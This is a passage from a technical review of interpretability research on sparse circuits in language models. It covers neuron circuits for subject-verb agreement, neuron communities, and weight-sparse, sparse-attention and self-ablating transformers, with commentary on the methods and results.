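A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover features like A, B and C. It maps an activation vector $x$ to a much longer vector

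$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function, for instance one that sets negative values to zero. A second matrix rebuilds $x$ from $f$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few nonzero entries in $f$, and each entry then counts as one feature. Part of $x$ always remains unexplained, and a circuit made of features has to treat this remainder as an extra unit, the error term.

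### Agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Because of superposition, many researchers expected circuits made of neurons to be large and hard to read. The experiments in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* suggest that neurons do as well as autoencoder features, at least for subject–verb agreement. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence:

- *The parents* (are, not is)
- *The secretaries near the cars* (have, not has)
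- *The athlete that the managers* (like, not likes)
- *The athlete that the managers like* (does, not do)

For each kind of unit, the experimenters scored units on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs with mean ablation. They measured faithfulness on the MIB benchmark's scale, where 1 is the full model. They also ablated the circuit itself and measured the rest of the model on the same scale, where 0 is best.

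Using integrated gradients, they found that circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of MLP outputs. They suggest this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, while nothing similar ties features to output coordinates. Earlier comparisons with autoencoders had used the output coordinates, which made the network's own units look worse than they would have if neurons had been used.

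Autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but this gap closed when the experimenters scored neurons with RelP. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests. That is about 0.04% of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The true share is even smaller, because the experimenters counted a neuron separately at each token position.

The comparison probably understates the size of the feature circuits, since they could include error terms. A single error term stands for everything an autoencoder failed to capture at that point, which may be a lot.

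The small neuron circuits apparently rely on intact attention heads, because each test ablates only the type of unit being compared. The 200 neurons therefore reproduce what the MLP blocks contribute to agreement when all the heads are intact. The test of the hand-made IOI circuit ablated attention heads and left the MLP blocks intact.

Connections between neurons look much less sparse. The experimenters took the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to about 500,000 edges between them, and needed about 100,000 of those edges to pass 80% faithfulness. (They call this 10% of the candidates, but by these counts it is 20%.) However, 200 neurons can have at most 19,900 edges between them, so if 200 neurons are enough, 19,900 edges are too. The experimenters probably needed 100,000 mainly because their method ranked the edges poorly.

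A case study examined what individual neurons do when the chat version of the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. On this question, 257 neurons passed the score threshold. The experimenters picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups and multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, and rescaling changed the top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

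These 23 neurons clearly have specific effects, but they make up less than a tenth of the circuit, and the experimenters had already excluded 12 others by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao's group aimed for a circuit small enough to describe in full. They used sentences like *The key to the cabinet*, which should continue with "is". Let $G$ be the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "is" and "are" (or another such pair of verbs). To test a circuit, they gave its units the values from the matching plural sentence, *The keys to the cabinet*, and measured how far $G$ moved towards its value on that sentence:

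$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{singular}} - G_{\text{patched}}}{G_{\text{singular}} - G_{\text{plural}}}$$

In the experiment, either sentence of a pair could be the starting point. $G$ was 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on their partners. Patching the 18 neurons and one head brought it to −2.29, so the sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83%. Patching everything the search covered gave 88%. This included the same head, the MLP blocks of layers 1–12 at the subject, and those of layers 14–15 at the last word, with about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit.

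Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond mainly to plurals. Head 13.7 carries the subject's grammatical number to the last word, where the other eight neurons make the verb forms more or less likely. A single direction in the head's output accounted for its effect, and patching the other 255 dimensions did almost nothing.

Comparing 83% with 88% overstates the neurons' importance. Patching the head alone gives 68%, so the 18 neurons add 15 points.

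The test is also more lenient than a faithfulness test because it leaves the rest of the network running normally. The scope excludes the first MLP block because ablating it damages the model generally. Yao and colleagues suggest that this block may be what first computes the noun's number. They describe their circuit as one main route for the number, not the complete mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal. They built the circuit partly by hand, adding neurons found by other methods and removing three that made little difference.

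Still, the circuit works beyond the sentences used to find it. Its sufficiency was 78% to 89% on three other sentence structures and 82% on 80 examples from Wikipedia. The circuit failed when the researchers added an adverb at the end.

### How the agreement circuit changed during training

Pythia's developers published the model's weights from many points in its training, so Yao and colleagues could follow the circuit over time. Pythia 1B reached 99% accuracy on agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000 and finished training at 94.8%.

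The circuit kept changing after the behaviour had settled. The researchers measured its size at the subject as the number of top-ranked neurons needed for at least 50% sufficiency and at least a 50% loss of $G$ under mean ablation. This estimate fell from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still in the set at the end of training.

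The same general trend appeared in ten versions of Pythia 410M trained from different random starting points. In most, the number of neurons fell early and levelled off about halfway through training. In two, it rose sharply again when training became unstable and the loss jumped.

The leading heads changed too, and none of the models had the same top three at step 2,000 as at the end of training. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15 carried the number at first, but head 13.7 had overtaken them by step 18,000. Many of the neurons stayed relevant but switched to the new head.

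A network can therefore do the same task about equally well with a larger or a smaller circuit, so the ease of a task does not fully explain why its circuit is small. The researchers suspect that the early, diffuse circuit helps the later one form, but they did not test this.

### Neuron groups that recur across ordinary text

The studies above chose in advance to examine agreement, which is a simple rule. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead started from ordinary text in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for groups of neurons that recur, because Li and Subramani had found that hardly any neurons recur across the prompts of a task.

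The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and used gradients to find the five most influential neurons in each layer at the last token. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and used a clustering algorithm to divide them into communities. They then tested communities of up to 128 neurons on ten million new prompts. A community explained a set of layers on a prompt if it passed three tests:

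- Zeroing the community changed the prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7).
- Zeroing nearly all MLP neurons in those layers also changed it by at least 0.7.
- Keeping the community while zeroing the other MLP neurons in those layers changed it little (at most 0.2).

Some community of neurons explained at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The share fell to 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. When each community was limited to 16 neurons, the share for at least one layer was still 6.7%.

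These explanations are partial, because the tests leave all the attention heads and the MLP blocks in other layers intact. They also leave intact some neurons that are among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. A community's size therefore excludes some of the general components it needs.

But the other 89.7% of prompts don't necessarily involve dense computation. The search covered only the last token, put each neuron in only one community at a time, and may have missed rare behaviours. The second test also excludes any set of layers whose removal hardly matters for the prompt. Shilov and colleagues therefore don't treat 10.3% as an upper limit.

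Most of the communities have fairly simple functions. Another language model classified 42% of them under common phrases, 20% under suppressing particular words, and about 4% under retrieval and computation. The last category includes a group of eight neurons for addition.

In the clearest example, six of the 86,016 MLP neurons in six layers, one in each layer, together favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Keeping only these six, plus four of the frequently influential neurons that the tests always leave intact, gave a median KL divergence of 0.053, while removing only the six gave 4.99.

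Scoring these six neurons one at a time would have badly understated their combined importance. On 100 prompts, the average divergence was 0.06 with all six present and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one missing. It rose to 0.68 with only the strongest one present and to 4.56 with none. The neurons partly duplicate each other, like the interchangeable heads in earlier sections. Not every community has this redundancy. Removing one neuron from a community for copying names raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

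### Sparse inputs to single neurons

Sparsity can also describe the wiring between units, whatever the task. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many earlier units each MLP neuron depends on in GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5. They scored each earlier neuron or attention output $s$ by how much its contribution to neuron $i$ varies:

$$R_{s \to i} = \langle w_i, u_s \rangle^2 \, \text{Var}(\hat{c}_s)$$

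Here $u_s$ is the direction in which $s$ writes, $w_i$ is the direction from which $i$ reads, and $\hat{c}_s$ is the activation of $s$ after normalisation. Most of the inner products are close to zero. The researchers report that a small set of high-scoring inputs preserves a neuron's activation when all its other inputs are replaced by their mean values. Making this replacement for every neuron at once left the model's perplexity largely unchanged at moderate levels of sparsity.

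Sparse inputs don't guarantee a small circuit, though. If every unit depends on 50 earlier units, a neuron can depend on up to 125,000 units three steps back, nearly as many as there are neurons in Pythia 1B. The score is also zero for any unit with a constant output, as it is with mean ablation.

### Training most weights to be zero

The models discussed so far were trained normally, and researchers looked for sparse circuits afterwards. Another approach is to train the model itself to be sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained the small Python-code transformers from the earlier template comparison, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the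 residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many channels.

They tested 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed each removed unit at its average activation over the training text. At any loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well.

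Part of this difference comes from how Gao and colleagues count edges. They count every nonzero weight between two units in the circuit as an edge, and their search removes whole units rather than single weights. In an ordinary model, 20 channels feeding 20 neurons have 400 edges. If only one weight in 16 were nonzero, the same 40 units would have 25 edges. A sixteenfold difference in edges could therefore accompany a much smaller difference in units.

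The circuits themselves are unusually simple. The one for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
3. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

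The parts of this circuit have 41 edges to the whole network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Ablating the circuits' units severely harmed performance on the tasks, so the rest of the network could not fully replace them. Still, the researchers interpreted three circuits by hand and chose them because they seemed simple. In one of the three, they also merged several redundant units and rescaled the rest to compensate. Even a network trained to be sparse can therefore contain some duplicates.

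### Removing attention between tokens

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from existing models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, and trained them further to use less attention. For each pair of token positions, a random switch $A_{ij}$ either keeps the link or cuts it:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^{\top} k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \Big[A \odot \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)\Big]V$$

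Ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a tiny weight, while a switch set to 0 removes the link entirely. Training minimises the expected number of open switches while keeping the loss near a fixed target.

After training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links on average and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. The targets allowed GPT-2's loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 and OLMo-7B's from 2.25 to 2.29, or about 2% and 4% higher perplexity.

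The researchers then ranked heads and links by activation patching and counted how many they needed for 90% of the logit difference on tasks such as IOI, Greater-Than and copying. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. In one copying example, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the extra training and 9 afterwards.

For each model, they tried zeros and means as the baseline and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. The two circuits in a comparison may therefore have different baselines, which weakens the comparison.

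The reduction in links is also less surprising given how few links remain active in the sparse models. An ordinary model has all its links active, and the sparse versions have between 227 and 455 times fewer, while their circuits are at most 97 times smaller. The circuits therefore take up a larger share of the links active on average, more than twice the ordinary model's share in every case. The reduction in heads is better evidence of a more concentrated computation, because the extra training didn't remove any heads directly.

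Sparse attention also makes circuits of features easier to trace. When a feature in one place affects a feature in another, attention heads often carry the effect. Draye and colleagues found that 90% of such an effect went through 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the sparse GPT-2 than in the original. For the prompt *The opposite of "large" is*, five heads carried 80% of the effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original.

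### Self-ablating transformers

Another way to encourage small circuits is to ablate most of the network during training. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) added learned gates to a model of about three million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. At every step the model made one prediction as usual and another with only the top $k$ units switched on, and the training loss was the sum of the two predictions' losses. After training, the researchers removed the gates, which left an ordinary transformer.

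ACDC, at a threshold of 0.03, found an IOI circuit with 79 edges in the ordinary model and circuits with between 30 and 70 edges in the eight self-ablating models. Autoencoders needed fewer active features to describe the self-ablating models' activations. In the one model tested, automatic explanations of neurons fitted slightly better (0.46 instead of 0.41).

Ferrao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their models are less sparse, because the L1 norm, which is the sum of absolute values, rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. But a list with more zeros can have a larger L1 norm. For example, the norm of (1, 1, 0, 0) is 2, while the norm of (3, 0, 0, 0) is 3. The increase therefore shows that the numbers became larger overall, but not that fewer of them were close to zero.

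The circuit sizes are not conclusive either. They come from one task, one threshold and one model per setting, with no report of how faithful the circuits are. They also don't change consistently with $k$. With gates that worked separately in each layer, the circuits had 36, 30, 54 and 36 edges at $k$ = 8, 4, 2 and 1.

### Scores for single weights on new text

If sparse training gives single weights clear roles, a description of a weight's role should also be accurate on new text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They zeroed one weight at a time, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe those tokens, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

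Removing a weight everywhere adds some loss. To score a function, they kept the weight only where the function applies and measured the recovery, which is the share of that added loss that disappears. They also kept the weight only where the function does *not* apply, which should recover almost nothing. The score is the smaller of the first recovery and one minus the second. Suppose removing a weight everywhere adds 0.0010 to the loss. If keeping it where the function applies leaves 0.0001 of that, the first recovery is 90%. If keeping it everywhere else leaves 0.00095, the second is 5%. The score is then the smaller of 0.90 and 0.95, which is 0.90. A weight passed if the score was at least 0.75 and the function applied to no more than half of all tokens.

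The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight had to pass reliably over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia 70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The gap between sparse and ordinary models is about two- or threefold on the original text and at least sixfold after resampling. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also estimated the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between weights rather than the choice of text. It was 85–90% in the sparse models and 47% in Pythia 70M.

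Effect size probably explains some of this. The score's denominator is the increase in loss from removing a weight, which is nearly always tiny in ordinary models, so small random changes can change the score a lot. However, the sparse models also did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size.

These scores measure whether someone can say *when* a weight matters, not how important it is or what it computes. Most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. The two story models come from J. Drori's 2026 essay *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, and the single-weight test doesn't address whether such circuits are faithful.

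### The cost in capability

Gao's group found that, with the total number of weights fixed, sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed led to both smaller circuits and better predictions. But the group had not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

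Self-ablation raised perplexity from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97, an increase of 13–22%. Sparse attention reduced performance the least and worked in the largest model, which had seven billion parameters. However, it leaves the MLP blocks, which hold most of the weights, as dense as before.

### From a sparse-trained model to an ordinary one

A compact circuit in a sparse-trained model shows that training can find a compact solution. An ordinary model may do the same task quite differently, because nothing in its training rewarded a small circuit. Wu and colleagues also found that different templates still used different edges in Gao's sparse-trained models, as they do in ordinary models.

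Because the loss barely changed, Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the attention in ordinary transformers is redundant. Their result shows that a model can learn to do without it. But the extra training also changed the weights, so the sparse model may have developed new routes to replace the old ones. Cutting the same links in the original model, with no further training, would better test whether it needed them.

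Gao's group has one piece of evidence that a sparse circuit can be informative about ordinary models. Their circuit for closing nested lists in Python averages a signal for opening brackets over all previous tokens, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. If the model works this way, a long list should lower the average and cause the model to miss the nesting. The full sparse model failed on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is consistent with the models sharing an algorithm, but other ways of counting brackets could also fail on long lists.

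They also train a sparse model together with bridges, which are simple maps that translate activations between it and an existing ordinary model before each attention and MLP block. The training objective rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the ordinary model's predictions when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. The results so far are preliminary. A sparse model that matched the ordinary one at every layer would be much better evidence of how the ordinary model works than a separately trained model with the same accuracy, because the intermediate steps would also have to agree. However, the ordinary model could still use many more weights and neurons between two bridges to get the same result.
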